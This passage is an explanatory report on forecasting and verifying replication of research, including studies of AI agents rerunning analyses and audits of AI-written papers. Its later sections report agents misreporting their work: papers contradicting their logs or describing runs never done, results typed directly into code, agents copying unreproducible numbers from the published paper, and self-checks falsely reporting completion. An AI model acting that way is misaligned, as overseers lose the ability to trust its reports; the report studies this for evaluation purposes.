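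The study also reports the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen claim that failed. Random guessing gives 0.5. Both methods had a median AUC of 0.76, so they ranked claims about equally well.

Expertise may matter less than one would expect. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025) compared beginners with more experienced participants, who used a structured process like that of repliCATS to judge claims from COVID-19 preprints. Both groups did better than chance, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Those preprints are perhaps the closest human precedent for the current surge in AI-generated papers, since people wrote them quickly and readers needed to judge them before anyone had time to run a replication.

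### How much the p-value already reveals

Some of the information that helps forecasters is printed in the paper itself. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology judged whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. They were right 59 percent of the time. When the researchers told participants how strong the original evidence was, accuracy rose to 67 percent, which is about the median for the repliCATS groups, though those groups judged different claims.

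Gordon and colleagues found a similar pattern in the pooled data from the early markets. Claims with an original p-value below 0.005 replicated 74 percent of the time, while significant claims with a higher p-value replicated 28 percent of the time. A forecaster who gave each claim its group's replication rate as a probability would have had a Brier score of a little under 0.20. This score relies on hindsight, since the rates were calculated from the same claims being forecast, but it shows how well a very crude rule can perform.

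Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, built a more careful version that doesn't use the replication results. They use the test statistics of a whole literature, such as experimental economics, to estimate how large its true effects tend to be relative to the noise. Some studies with a p-value of 0.05 measured a large true effect, and others measured a small one that chance exaggerated. From the estimated mix of the two, they calculate how often a new study of the same size would be significant in the same direction.

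The estimated chances of replication are low. In experimental economics, a claim with a p-value of 0.05 has a 0.25 chance of replicating at the original sample size, and a claim with a p-value of 0.01 has a 0.40 chance. The p-value has to be below 0.00006 for the chance to reach 0.8. When Vu and Faridani used the method to forecast the results of older replication projects, its Brier score was 0.216, compared with 0.220 for prediction markets.

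By this measure, a formula using one number per paper barely beats a market of experts, and the traders' optimism may account for the difference. If prices in these projects were 0.14 too high on average, as in Gordon's pooled data, optimism added 0.02 to the markets' score, where lower is better, and corrected prices would have scored about 0.200. In the pooled data, prices also correlated more strongly with the outcomes (0.58) than Gordon's two-way split by p-value did (0.46). Traders therefore probably learn something from reading the paper, but it is fairly modest, and the formula costs nothing to run.

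### Machines trained to copy people

Before SCORE, machine forecasts had looked promising. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) trained statistical models on data from four replication projects and tested them by cross-validation, which means fitting a model to part of the data and checking it on the rest. But a model can do well on this test by learning patterns specific to those four projects.

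SCORE paid for three automated systems. Pennsylvania State University built Synthetic Markets, a prediction market whose traders were all programs. The University of Southern California built MACROSCORE, and the company TwoSix Technologies built A+. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the systems matched the overall distribution of human judgements modestly well but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not.

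This may be partly because the systems were built to predict what human experts would say about a claim. Their designers presumably chose that target because SCORE had human judgements on thousands of claims and replication results for very few. A system that imitates imperfect forecasters usually predicts outcomes less well than they do. Suppose human scores have a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes, as prices did in Hong Kong, and the machine's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the human scores. If the machine has no other information about the outcomes, its correlation with them is 0.43 × 0.5, or about 0.22. A test with 37 claims could not reliably distinguish that from zero. Matching the distribution of the experts' scores is even less demanding, since a system could do it by assigning the same scores to claims at random.

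Adam Russell, who started SCORE at DARPA, hoped for something like a credit score for science. The New York Times (2026) asked Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, whether machines could provide one. "We're not there yet," he replied, although he thought the systems were picking up some kind of signal.

### Three rounds of an open contest

In 2025 the Center for Open Science invited anyone to try forecasting replication. Its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) describes the first round. Teams received hundreds of past replication results for training. For each of 132 new SCORE claims, they got a sentence or two stating the claim, details of the paper and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They could use any automated method, including language models, and submit up to three sets of confidence scores. Nobody had yet published the replication results, so teams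 could not look them up and language models could not have memorised them.

All ten teams did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, which has a Brier score of 0.25. They did better than random numbers between 0 and 1, which have an expected score of 0.33. The teams' poor results are odd because p-values had predicted replication well in older projects. Either the teams used the p-values poorly, or p-values are less informative about SCORE claims, many of which come from analyses of existing survey data.

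The table shows all three rounds, using each team's best set of scores. The last column gives the difference in replication rate between the fifth of claims the teams rated highest and the fifth they rated lowest.

| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Share that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Top fifth minus bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 52% | 0 | 4 points |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 55% | 15 | 45 points |
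| 3 | 15 | 41 | 46% | 8 | 32 points |

For the second round, the organisers added the first round's results to the training data. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and median accuracy from 51 to 63 percent. According to the preprint, "nearly all" models beat 0.25. Every team in its table did, but the table leaves out each team's weaker entries. Forecasts for claims that replicated still overlapped heavily with forecasts for claims that failed. The Center for Open Science found that scores for claims that failed still centred on 0.5, while those for claims that replicated centred on about 0.6.

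In the third round, the claims came from a different source, the Replicability Project: Health Behavior. Seven of the 15 teams did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5. The forecasts still separated claims that replicated from those that didn't fairly well: 61 percent of the top fifth replicated, compared with 29 percent of the bottom fifth. The Center for Open Science thinks the larger problem was calibration. Claims with very high confidence scores replicated much less often than those scores implied, possibly because teams had trained on claims that replicated more often.

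A wrong base rate can explain only part of the decline. If a team's forecasts were 8 to 10 percentage points too high but otherwise perfectly calibrated, its Brier score would rise by 0.006 to 0.01. That would take a team from 0.245 to just over 0.25, but some teams scored much worse. The sample is also very small. Even if the true replication rate in health behaviour were 54 percent, a sample of 41 claims would show a rate of 46 percent or less about one time in five.

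The Center for Open Science has promised a fuller analysis in autumn 2026, including a comparison with SCORE's automated systems. So far the contest suggests that machines can learn to rank claims from a literature they have trained on and keep much of this ability in a neighbouring field. But their confidence scores are too unreliable to use in that second field without fresh replications.

### Language models and remembered results

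The contest results do not separate language models from other methods. In studies that test language models directly, a model's training data may have included the replication results. A model trained on reports that a famous experiment failed to replicate will appear to forecast that experiment very well, but may be useless on a paper from last week. The experiments in the Hong Kong markets would make a particularly poor test, since half of them have more than a thousand citations.

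*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) used models as substitutes for the participants rather than as forecasters. The researchers had a model repeatedly answer as the participants in each experimental condition would, then checked whether the original effect appeared. The effect rarely appeared for studies that had failed to replicate with people, but it appeared for only some of the studies that had replicated, so its absence is weak evidence against a claim. Small open models did about as well as GPT-4o. All of these models are now far behind the best available, and the method applies only to experiments that a model can take part in by answering questions.

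*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) does more to prevent models from recalling results from their training. The researchers gave language models the registrations and analysis plans that economists had filed before their experiments and asked for forecasts of the effects. The models had no access to the internet or other tools, and the researchers used the models' training cut-off dates to limit which results they could have already learned. The forecasts were generally very accurate, although the researchers acknowledge that a model might have learned some results despite its cut-off date.

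Forecasting an effect from a plan differs from deciding whether a published claim will replicate, but it could help with that decision. If a model draws on hundreds of similar trials to predict that reminders will raise attendance by two points, and an AI agent reports 15, a checker has a good reason to look at the agent's code.

Another way to check for memorization is to ask the model what it remembers. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), a study of whether language models can rerun published analyses, asked Claude Opus 4.7 about 180 papers. The model claimed to recall 14 of them, but none of the main effect sizes it gave for those 14 came within 0.20 of the true value, on a scale where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect.

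This is reassuring about rerunning an analysis, where the answer is a number, but less so about forecasting, where a model only needs to have memorized whether a finding held up. The contest had a better safeguard in its first two rounds, when it used unpublished results. SCORE's results came out in April 2026 and may be in the training data of any model trained since then, so researchers need new replications for each new generation of models.

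### People and programs in one market

If people and machines notice different things, combining them might work better than using either alone. Chakravorti and colleagues tested this with the 12-hour markets described in the previous section, in which people traded alongside programs that each represented one past replication. In April 2023, before the results were public, 97 researchers traded on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. Each claim had one market with only programs and another with both people and programs. The 15 claims from economics, sociology and psychology also had a market with only people.

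Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the mixed markets matched or outperformed the program-only markets except in marketing and education, but the markets' closing prices support a less favorable interpretation.

The program-only market priced every claim between 0.61 and 0.76, so it forecast that all 30 would replicate, as a reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, also noted. Seventeen did, so 17 of its forecasts were correct. The average price in this market was 0.67 for the claims that replicated and 0.66 for those that failed, so the programs could hardly tell them apart. In the mixed market, traders moved the prices of five claims below 0.5. Three of those five replicated, so the mixed market made 16 correct forecasts, one fewer than the program-only market.

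The table gives the number of correct forecasts and the Brier scores that follow from the published prices.

| Claims | Forecaster | Correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Programs only | 17 | 0.249 |
| All 30 | People and programs | 16 | 0.246 |
| All 30 | A constant 0.57 | 17 | 0.246 |
| 15 with a people-only market | Programs only | 8 | 0.262 |
| 15 with a people-only market | People and programs | 7 | 0.258 |
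| 15 with a people-only market | People only | 9 | 0.244 |

The constant 0.57 is the actual replication rate, which nobody knew in advance, but comparing the mixed market with it shows how little the market added. On the 15 claims where a comparison is possible, people did slightly better without the programs. They may have done better still, because the table of results gives one sociology claim a human price of 0.23 but marks it as a forecast of success. If the label is right and the price should have been 0.77, people were right on 10 of the 15 claims, with a Brier score of 0.208.

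The study's favourable conclusion rests on a different measure, the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between price and outcome without squaring. This measure rewards exaggeration. If a claim has a chance p of replicating and the forecast is f, the expected error is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = p + f(1 − 2p).

When a claim is more likely than not to replicate, the expected absolute error keeps falling as the forecast rises, so the best forecast is always 1. Forecasting that all 30 of these claims were certain to replicate would have given a mean absolute error of 0.433, lower than the mixed markets' 0.454 and the programs' 0.470.

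The experiment provides little evidence about how a market with today's AI traders would behave. Its programs compared 41 features of a paper with those of past replications, and they could not read an argument or notice a mistake in it. They also had much more money than the human traders, who may have had too little to correct them. With 30 claims, a difference of one or two correct forecasts is not meaningful.

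### What 77 percent accuracy is worth

Suppose human forecasters are right 77 percent of the time. If half of 1,000 claims would replicate, and the forecasters are equally good at recognising claims that would replicate and claims that would fail, they will approve 385 that would replicate and 115 that would fail. Someone who relies only on the approved claims will be wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for someone who relies on all 1,000.

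These forecasts are useful for choosing which claims to replicate. A sponsor who can fund 100 replications will find about 50 failures by choosing claims at random and about 77 by choosing from those that forecasters rejected. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues tested whether a market can make this kind of selection in practice. The same forecasts are poor as a final verdict, because the sponsor would publish 115 claims that fail to replicate and discard 115 that would have replicated.

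A forecaster who gives each claim a 0.77 or 0.23 probability of replicating, and is right 77 percent of the time, has a Brier score of 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.177. This would meet the Center for Open Science's target of 0.20 for automated methods, which a forecaster of this kind could reach with about 72 percent accuracy. But the forecaster has to be calibrated as well as accurate, and the third round of the contest suggests that calibration worsens before accuracy does when the literature changes.

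The value of the forecasts also depends heavily on what share of claims would replicate. If only 100 of 1,000 claims would replicate, forecasters with the same skill would approve 77 of those and 207 of the others. Almost three-quarters of the claims they approved would fail, even though 77 percent of their forecasts would be right. If 900 would replicate, the forecasters would be right less often than somebody who approved every claim.

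### Why none of this carries over to AI-generated papers yet

Nobody knows which of those cases AI-generated research resembles. The human-written literatures in these tests all had replication rates around one half, and forecasters could learn this from earlier projects. An AI agent's output may be much worse. Most of the AI-written papers in the study by Lee, Kim and colleagues failed on integrity, although such a paper can still reach a conclusion that replicates. The replication rate may also differ between agents and change with each new model, so even an accurate estimate of it could be out of date within months.

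The clues may not work for AI-generated research either. The programs in the mixed market relied partly on information about authors, journals and funding, which is of little use when an agent wrote the paper and it was never submitted to a journal. Losing the p-value as a clue would matter more, because it is the most informative one in the human literature. Vu and Faridani show that their formula still works when journals publish only significant results, because it is calculated only for claims with a given p-value. But they assume that each study produces one honest estimate. An agent that tests 1,000 unrelated effects, none of them real, has a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one p-value below 0.005. Gordon's rule would give that finding a 74 percent chance of replicating, but its true chance is about 2.5 percent.

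Human readers might do better or worse than a formula on papers by AI agents. Experienced researchers have learned over years to recognize careless human work, but a fluent paper by an agent may show none of the same signs. Unlike most of the papers in SCORE, it may also come with a complete working record, which no forecaster in these tests had.

To measure how accurately people and machines forecast whether AI-generated claims will replicate, a sponsor would need a large set of such claims, forecasts made before anyone knows the results, and replications of a random sample of the claims. Measuring an accuracy of about 77 percent to within five points either way would take around 270 replications, close to the number of claims that SCORE tested with several hundred researchers.

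## Who settles whether a claim held up, and can AI agents do it?

Nobody can score a forecast or pay a bounty until a resolver has ruled on the claim. The resolver has to decide what counts as the same question, which analysis to run and how close the new result must come to the old one. Competent people decide these things differently, so rulings depend on judgment, although they appear as plain facts in the examples so far.

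### One finding, two replications

A hypothetical study of 2,000 appointments in each group finds that text-message reminders raise attendance by six percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.4 to 8.6. Two teams then try to replicate the finding. The first studies 20,000 appointments and finds an effect of 1.5 points (interval 0.3 to 2.7). The second studies only 800 and finds an effect of 5 points (interval −0.9 to 10.9).

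| Criterion | 20,000 appointments, 1.5 points | 800 appointments, 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Significant effect in the original direction | Pass | Fail |
| Original effect inside the replication's interval | Fail | Pass |
| Replication effect inside the original's interval | Fail | Pass |
| Significant effect when both studies are combined | Pass | Pass |

Under the contract used in SCORE, traders who bet on success win on the first replication, although its effect is only a quarter of the size claimed. They lose on the second, although its effect nearly matches the original.

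Andrew Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, including these four, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. Correlations between pairs of criteria ranged from 0.20 to 0.98, with a median of 0.51. Combining the original study with the replication gave the highest success rate, partly because this method counts the original evidence again. The success rate was lowest when the original effect had to fall inside the replication's interval, a criterion that also fails replications that find a much larger effect than the original.

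The replicators' own opinions on whether a claim held up matched statistical significance almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98. This could mean that significance captures what scientists care about, or just that these scientists were used to judging by it. Tyner and colleagues say that other raters might use different criteria, and that researchers have not agreed on which is best.

A sponsor can prevent arguments about the criterion by writing one into the contract. Defining what counts as the same question is harder. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A replication today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' country, and the right choice depends on a theory of why the original effect occurred. SCORE's teams had their designs peer reviewed before they started, which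 at least settled such questions before anybody knew the result.

Tyner and colleagues also think the verdict on any one study matters little in the long run, because evidence accumulates. That may be right for science, but the verdict still matters to a trader, whose contract pays out based on the single replication the sponsor paid for.

### When analysts disagree about the same data

A resolver who uses the original data avoids some of these problems but still has to choose an analysis. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Balazs Aczel and 490 co-authors took one claim from each of 100 human-written papers and had at least five analysts independently reanalyse the data for each claim. Other researchers then judged whether each analysis was statistically appropriate.

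According to the Center for Open Science, only 34 percent of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect, and 57 percent came within 0.20, which is conventionally a small effect in itself. The conclusions agreed more often than the effect sizes did. Of the reanalyses, 74 percent supported the original conclusion, 24 percent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 percent found the opposite.

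A sponsor who hires one analyst to resolve a claim therefore has about a one-in-four chance of getting a conclusion that differs from the paper's, even if nobody has made a mistake. Error bounties would make this worse, because several hunters can each try their own analysis and submit only the ones that contradict the paper. If each of five analyses had an independent 74 percent chance of agreeing with the paper, at least one would disagree 78 percent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since disagreement presumably clusters in the more fragile papers. A bounty for any defensible analysis that contradicts a paper would still pay out on many reasonable papers, so the sponsor has to either say in advance how many analyses must disagree or pay only for outright errors.

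### Why not just rerun the code?

Many AI-generated papers make purely computational claims, in which an agent wrote some code, ran it and reported a number. It seems pointless to run a market on whether the number is right, because a rerun might take an afternoon. The sponsor could check every paper instead of a small random sample, with no traders to pay. In mathematics, Tomašev and colleagues point out that formal languages such as Lean, in which a program checks each step of a proof, have greatly reduced the work of validating results. A person still has to check that the formal statement is the theorem the paper claims to prove, but that is much less work than reading the proof.

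This plan usually fails at the first step for human-written papers, because the materials are missing. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for the data behind 600 of the papers in SCORE. The team searched the papers, journal websites and online repositories, then emailed the authors. They obtained data for 24 percent of the papers.

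They also had analysts try to reproduce results from 143 papers. A reproduction was precise if every statistic matched the published one. It was approximate if every effect came within 15 percent of the original and every p-value within 0.05. By the Center for Open Science's account, the results depended heavily on what the analysts had to work with:

| Papers | At least approximately reproduced | Precisely reproduced |
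|---|---|---|
| All 143 papers | 74% | 54% |
| Original data and code shared | 91% | 77% |
| Dataset rebuilt from public sources | 38% | 11% |

The overall success rate is 74 percent among the papers tested but only 17.5 percent among all 600 papers in the sample. A contract that pays if a result reproduces needs a rule for cases where there is nothing to rerun. If the bets are refunded, a producer with a doubtful result can avoid a verdict by losing the data.

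Rerunning an analysis takes judgement too. Miske and colleagues counted seven papers as failures because the analysts found the materials insufficient or unusable, which could mean that the result was wrong or only that the files were poor. When several teams tried the same claim, the rules for combining their verdicts favoured success. In the analysts' own opinion, 62 percent of papers were reproduced, compared with 72 percent by the numerical criteria. These figures come from the accepted manuscript, whose counts differ slightly from the published ones.

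AI-generated research should be easier to rerun, because the agent produces its code and data on a computer and can save all of it. A sponsor can refuse to score a paper that arrives without a working record. The 91 percent for papers with data and code is then the more relevant comparison, though about one in eleven of those papers still didn't come close to its published numbers.

Some computations are also too big to repeat. Liu and colleagues quote a warning from the US National Academies that reproducibility is "largely theoretical" for supercomputer runs on the scale of Titan, a machine at a US national laboratory. Claims about training very large AI models have the same problem. For claims like these, a sponsor may have to rerun a random few and use forecasts for the rest, as with clinical trials.

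### How well agents rerun other people's work

Reproducing a paper by hand is slow, so sponsors who want every AI-generated paper rerun will need agents to do it. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a human team that spent about 45 hours reproducing the tables and a figure from one 1996 paper.

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested two agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex. They took the data and code of 54 human-written papers, removed anything that identified the paper, and switched off web search. Then they asked the agents for 221 specific results, such as a coefficient or a reading from a plot. Claude Code got 93.4 percent of the results right, and got every result right for 78.0 percent of the papers. The figures for Codex were 62.1 and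 35.8 percent.

Much of the difference came from whether the agents could get the code to run. Some scripts needed packages that weren't installed or looked for files in a folder on the original author's computer. Claude Code fixed all of these problems, while Codex produced no answer for 17.8 percent of the tasks.

Earlier scores were far lower. On the hardest tier of CORE-Bench, a test of rerunning published code in computer science, social science and medicine, the best agent scored 19 percent in 2024. In the first results from PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference, the best agent scored 27 percent and human experts scored 41 percent. Both agent scores come from models that are now well out of date, and PaperBench is a much harder task than running someone else's code.

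Recall of published answers probably doesn't explain the new results, since Claude Code did about as well on papers published after its training data ended. But it may have inflated scores on older tests. Both agents scored 100 percent on CORE-Bench's social-science papers when they could see titles and authors. When Alizadeh and colleagues removed these, Claude Code's score fell to 88.9 percent and Codex's to 76.5 percent. Without them, Codex also failed to finish 16.7 percent of the tasks, so the deleted text may have helped it both recall the answers and run the code.

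Suppose a sponsor uses an agent as the resolver for 1,000 papers, of which 950 would reproduce if a careful person reran them. If the agent gets every number right in only 78 percent of those 950, it will wrongly report 209 failures. Even if it also catches all 50 bad papers, about four in five of its reported failures will be its own mistakes. The sponsor could still save a lot of work by having people recheck only the 259 reported failures, but a bounty that paid out automatically on the agent's reports would mostly reward false alarms.

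False approvals may be worse, because nobody rechecks a paper that passed. The benchmark gives little guidance on them. Alizadeh and colleagues included only results that had come out the same in three manual runs, plus ten tasks in which necessary data or code was missing. No task had code that ran properly but gave a different number from the paper's, which is the case a resolver most needs to catch.

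The ten impossible tasks do suggest how an agent might get such a case wrong. With only the code and data, both agents correctly reported every time that the result could not be reproduced. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 63.3 percent and Codex's to 90.0 percent, because the agents tended to copy the missing number from the paper. The researchers then tried a prompt that encouraged the agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose whichever came closest to the published result. With that prompt, accuracy was 70.0 percent for Claude Code and 60.0 percent for Codex.

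Claude Code scored 70.0 with the leading prompt and 63.3 when it had the paper and an ordinary prompt, so the leading prompt did not lower its score further. The difference is only two answers out of 30, from ten tasks run three times each. Alizadeh and colleagues present the 70.0 as a drop from 100, but the 100 came from runs in which Claude Code had no paper to copy from. Codex went from three wrong answers to 12, so the wording does seem to have mattered for Codex.

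The obvious remedy is to hide the published results from the agent. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, built a system that does this for 48 human-written social-science papers whose results people had already reproduced. One part of the system extracts a description of the methods from the paper. An agent then uses that description and the data to write its own code and fill in the results table, without seeing the paper, the original code or the published numbers. A fixed procedure compares the agent's table with the published one cell by cell, so no language model judges whether they are close enough.

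The agents largely recovered the published results, though success varied considerably between models and papers. Kohler and colleagues traced some failures to the agents and others to papers that did not fully describe their methods. That distinction matters if money depends on the verdict, because a claim may be correct even if the paper describes its methods incompletely. Incomplete descriptions also tempt people to aim for the published result, a temptation that isolation removes. The human team that spent 45 hours on one paper found that it didn't fully specify how to code Hispanic respondents or build its scale of racism, and warned that anyone filling in such gaps could end up "force-fitting" the analysis to match the published numbers.

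*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* describes a looser form of replication, in which the agent Faraday tries to recreate a paper's findings. The researchers asked authors from four papers to comment on Faraday's version of one figure from each. The authors praised parts of the work, including a "nice and clever toy task design". In a replication market, such a design would worry traders, because if the agent that settles a contract invents its own toy task, the contract pays according to the agent's reinterpretation of the claim.

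### The errors that agents missed

A resolver may also have to find mistakes that a rerun would repeat. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and the rest let ChatGPT lead with minimal guidance. All the teams tried to reproduce published social-science results, find coding errors and propose robustness checks.

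The human-only teams reproduced 94 percent of results, the AI-assisted teams 91 percent and the AI-led teams 37 percent. The AI-led teams also took longer and suggested weaker robustness checks. In an earlier version of the study, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, human-only teams found 1.1 more major errors per team than AI-led teams and 0.7 more than AI-assisted teams.

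The 37 percent success rate is out of date as a measure of what agents can do. Brodeur and colleagues call it a likely lower bound, and they used a general-purpose chatbot, while Alizadeh and colleagues used agents built to run and repair code. The two studies' success rates aren't directly comparable, though, because Alizadeh and colleagues had excluded papers whose code didn't work. The result on errors is harder to dismiss. An agent can extract a coefficient from working code without noticing that the code counts cancelled appointments as kept, so the newer benchmark doesn't show whether better agents have caught up with people at finding such errors. The AI-assisted teams also included human experts, yet they found fewer major errors than experts working without AI. A sponsor who puts a person in charge of an AI resolver therefore can't assume that the person will catch what the AI misses.

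### What a correct rerun leaves open

A successful rerun shows that the reported numbers follow from the code and data, but not that the code tests the right thing. Miske and colleagues list several ways a precisely reproducible result can be wrong, including coding errors in the data, a confounded design, and a researcher who ran many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

In machine learning, the most important version of this problem is leaked test data. Suppose an agent claims that its new training method raises a model's test score from 82 to 86 percent, but 30 percent of the test questions were in the new model's training data. The model gets all of those right and 80 percent of the others, so its score is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 80 = 86. Anyone who reruns the code will get 86 again. On new questions the model would score 80, which is worse than the old method if the old score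 wasn't inflated by leaked questions. To find the leak, somebody has to compare the training data with the test questions or test the model on new ones.

New data doesn't always help either. Suppose the first clinic sent reminders only to patients who had given a mobile number, and those patients were more likely to turn up anyway. If the resolver uses existing records from a second clinic that did the same, the six points will appear again, and the market will pay out on an effect that doesn't exist. A trial that sent reminders to randomly chosen patients would expose the problem. Tyner and colleagues warn about shared flaws of this kind, and the replications for 66 of their 164 papers used existing data.

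So the objection to markets is right about a narrow set of claims. A sponsor with a complete working record should rerun it before paying anyone to forecast anything, because betting on whether a script outputs 86 wastes the traders' time. A market is worth its cost for predicting whether the method would still score 86 on questions that nobody has seen. Since SCORE's measures of credibility were only weakly related, a successful rerun is a poor guide to how the method would perform on those new questions.

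### Proof that an experiment took place

A sponsor can watch a rerun, but usually learns about a laboratory test from a file that the laboratory sends. To test an agent's claim that a new compound kills a certain bacterium, for example, someone has to make the compound, put it in a dish with the bacterium and measure what happens.

Tomašev and colleagues call this the "oracle problem". They imagine markets in scientific ideas that run on smart contracts, programs that release a payment automatically once a condition is met. The program can check whether a number in a file exceeds 0.5, but not whether anyone did the experiment. If people type in the results, a careless or dishonest entry triggers the payment just as a true one does. Ordinary replication markets and bounties paid by a human clerk have the same problem, but automatic payment removes the clerk's chance to notice something suspicious.

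They propose that the instrument sign its own data. A secure chip inside the instrument, next to the sensor, holds a secret key. When the instrument takes a measurement, the chip computes a hash of the raw readings, the time and the machine's settings. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters a single digit of the data. The chip signs the hash with the secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the data came from that instrument and that nobody has edited it since. The payment program checks the signature before it releases the money.

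This would stop someone from making up a spreadsheet or improving a few readings afterwards. But a laboratory could still put the wrong sample in front of the sensor, such as a known antibiotic instead of the new compound, and obtain a valid signature. Tomašev and colleagues accept that sensor spoofing and the origin of the compounds would need separate monitoring, which brings back the human inspectors the system was meant to replace.

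Honest laboratories can also sign misleading data. Tomašev and colleagues mention contamination, trace impurities and drifting equipment as reasons for a false null result. A laboratory could also run an experiment 20 times and submit only the run that worked, and every reading it submitted would be genuine. Tomašev and colleagues propose a registry where institutions would publish a hash of the settings for every experiment they carry out. They designed it to stop agents from repeating each other's failures, but it could also help reveal selective reporting. If the instrument itself made the entries, a missing run would leave a gap in the sequence.

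A resolver might replace laboratory experiments with a simulation, which an agent can run by itself. Tomašev and colleagues would allow simulations as filters but not as substitutes for real experiments, because most simulations are crude approximations and agents are particularly good at finding solutions that exploit their flaws. Testing a compound in the same simulator that an agent used to optimise it would be especially unreliable.

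Signed data is also most useful where an instrument produces the result. Automated laboratories that accept experiments as orders from a program are the natural place to start, and an AI agent could act as resolver there by ordering the test and reading the signed output. Settling the claim about text-message reminders this way would be much harder, because a receptionist records whether each patient turned up, and a signature on the clinic's database would prove only that the receptionist had typed the entry.

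## What have audits of AI-generated papers found?

An auditor can start as soon as a paper arrives, without waiting for a clinic or laboratory to repeat the study. Several teams have audited papers written by AI agents, so their results apply directly to AI-generated research, unlike the results on forecasting.

### Fifteen problems and three gates

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to suggest follow-ups to their own papers that nobody had yet published. This gave 15 problems that an agent could tackle by computation alone, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. About half are exploratory in this way, with no single number to maximise.

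Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems. For each problem, the agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a task description that included every condition the follow-up had to meet. It had internet access and no time limit, and had to submit a paper, code and logs. When it stopped, the researchers restarted it to review its own work, for up to five rounds.

Nobody knew the right answers, so the researchers turned each scientist's conditions into a rubric, a list of narrow questions that a paper either passes or fails. (Claude Opus 5 wrote the first drafts, and the scientists made 112 edits to the rubrics and task descriptions.) The questions form three gates:

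- **Integrity**: whether the paper honestly describes the work. For example, every reported number must trace to an entry in the logs.
- **Completeness**: whether the agent handed in everything required, such as a timestamped plan from before the evaluation runs.
- **The scientist's bar**: whether the work succeeds. In one problem, a new model of the forces between atoms had to predict energies at least as accurately as the existing model.

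OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra graded every paper four times. A paper passed a question if it passed in at least three of the four gradings, and it cleared a gate only if it passed every question in that gate. None of the 135 papers cleared all three gates.

| Gate | Papers that passed every question | Papers that passed at least 90% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 21 | 31 |
| Completeness | 1 | 15 |
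| The scientist's bar | 0 | 12 |

Passing every question is a strict requirement. A paper faced about 18 integrity questions on average, and a paper with an independent 95 percent chance of passing each would pass all 18 only 40 percent of the time. But 104 of the 135 papers also failed a more lenient standard of passing 90 percent of the integrity questions.

All 21 papers that cleared the integrity gate came from three agents: GPT-6 Astra (11 of its 15 papers), GPT-5.6 Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4). Models may be improving quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90 percent of its integrity questions, up from 60 percent for Opus 5, so the overall count of 114 failures could soon be out of date.

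### What the judge objected to

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the judge's written reasons for its verdicts. The table lists the most common integrity defects, with Lee and colleagues' count for each and an example of the kind Alfaqeeh and colleagues found. Many papers had more than one defect.

| Defect | Papers, of 135 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The paper does not match the code | 90 | The paper describes a term in the model that the final simulation never applied |
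| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 | The paper gives 400 rounds of training, and the logs show 320 |
| The paper describes work that the agent did not do | 68 | The paper reports ten repeat runs, and the agent did nine |

These examples vary greatly in importance. Doing nine runs instead of ten would hardly change a conclusion, but a simulation that omits the term under study may be worthless. The judge counted both as integrity failures, so the 114 papers include some with a false detail and others with no valid result.

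The judge rarely found blatant cheating. Two papers presented results as computed when the agent had typed them directly into the code. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that papers failed only 5 percent of the questions about selective reporting, compared with 52 percent of those about whether the paper matched the code. The 5 percent figure is reassuring only if the logs include the runs the agent discarded.

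### How the agents checked their own work

Lee and colleagues also examined the logs of 64 runs. An AI agent proposed possible problems, and three of the researchers reviewed each one. In 58 of the runs, the agent that carried out the run had been too lenient in checking its own work.

In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its script launched them at only one. Claude then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but based the check on the script's list of runs instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started.

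In another, Claude Opus 4.8 reported that it had verified the full paper "end to end". More than 500 steps later, it found that a table listed 17 features while the text described 27. Many of its checks had been searches for leftover placeholders and formatting errors, which cannot establish that a paper is correct.

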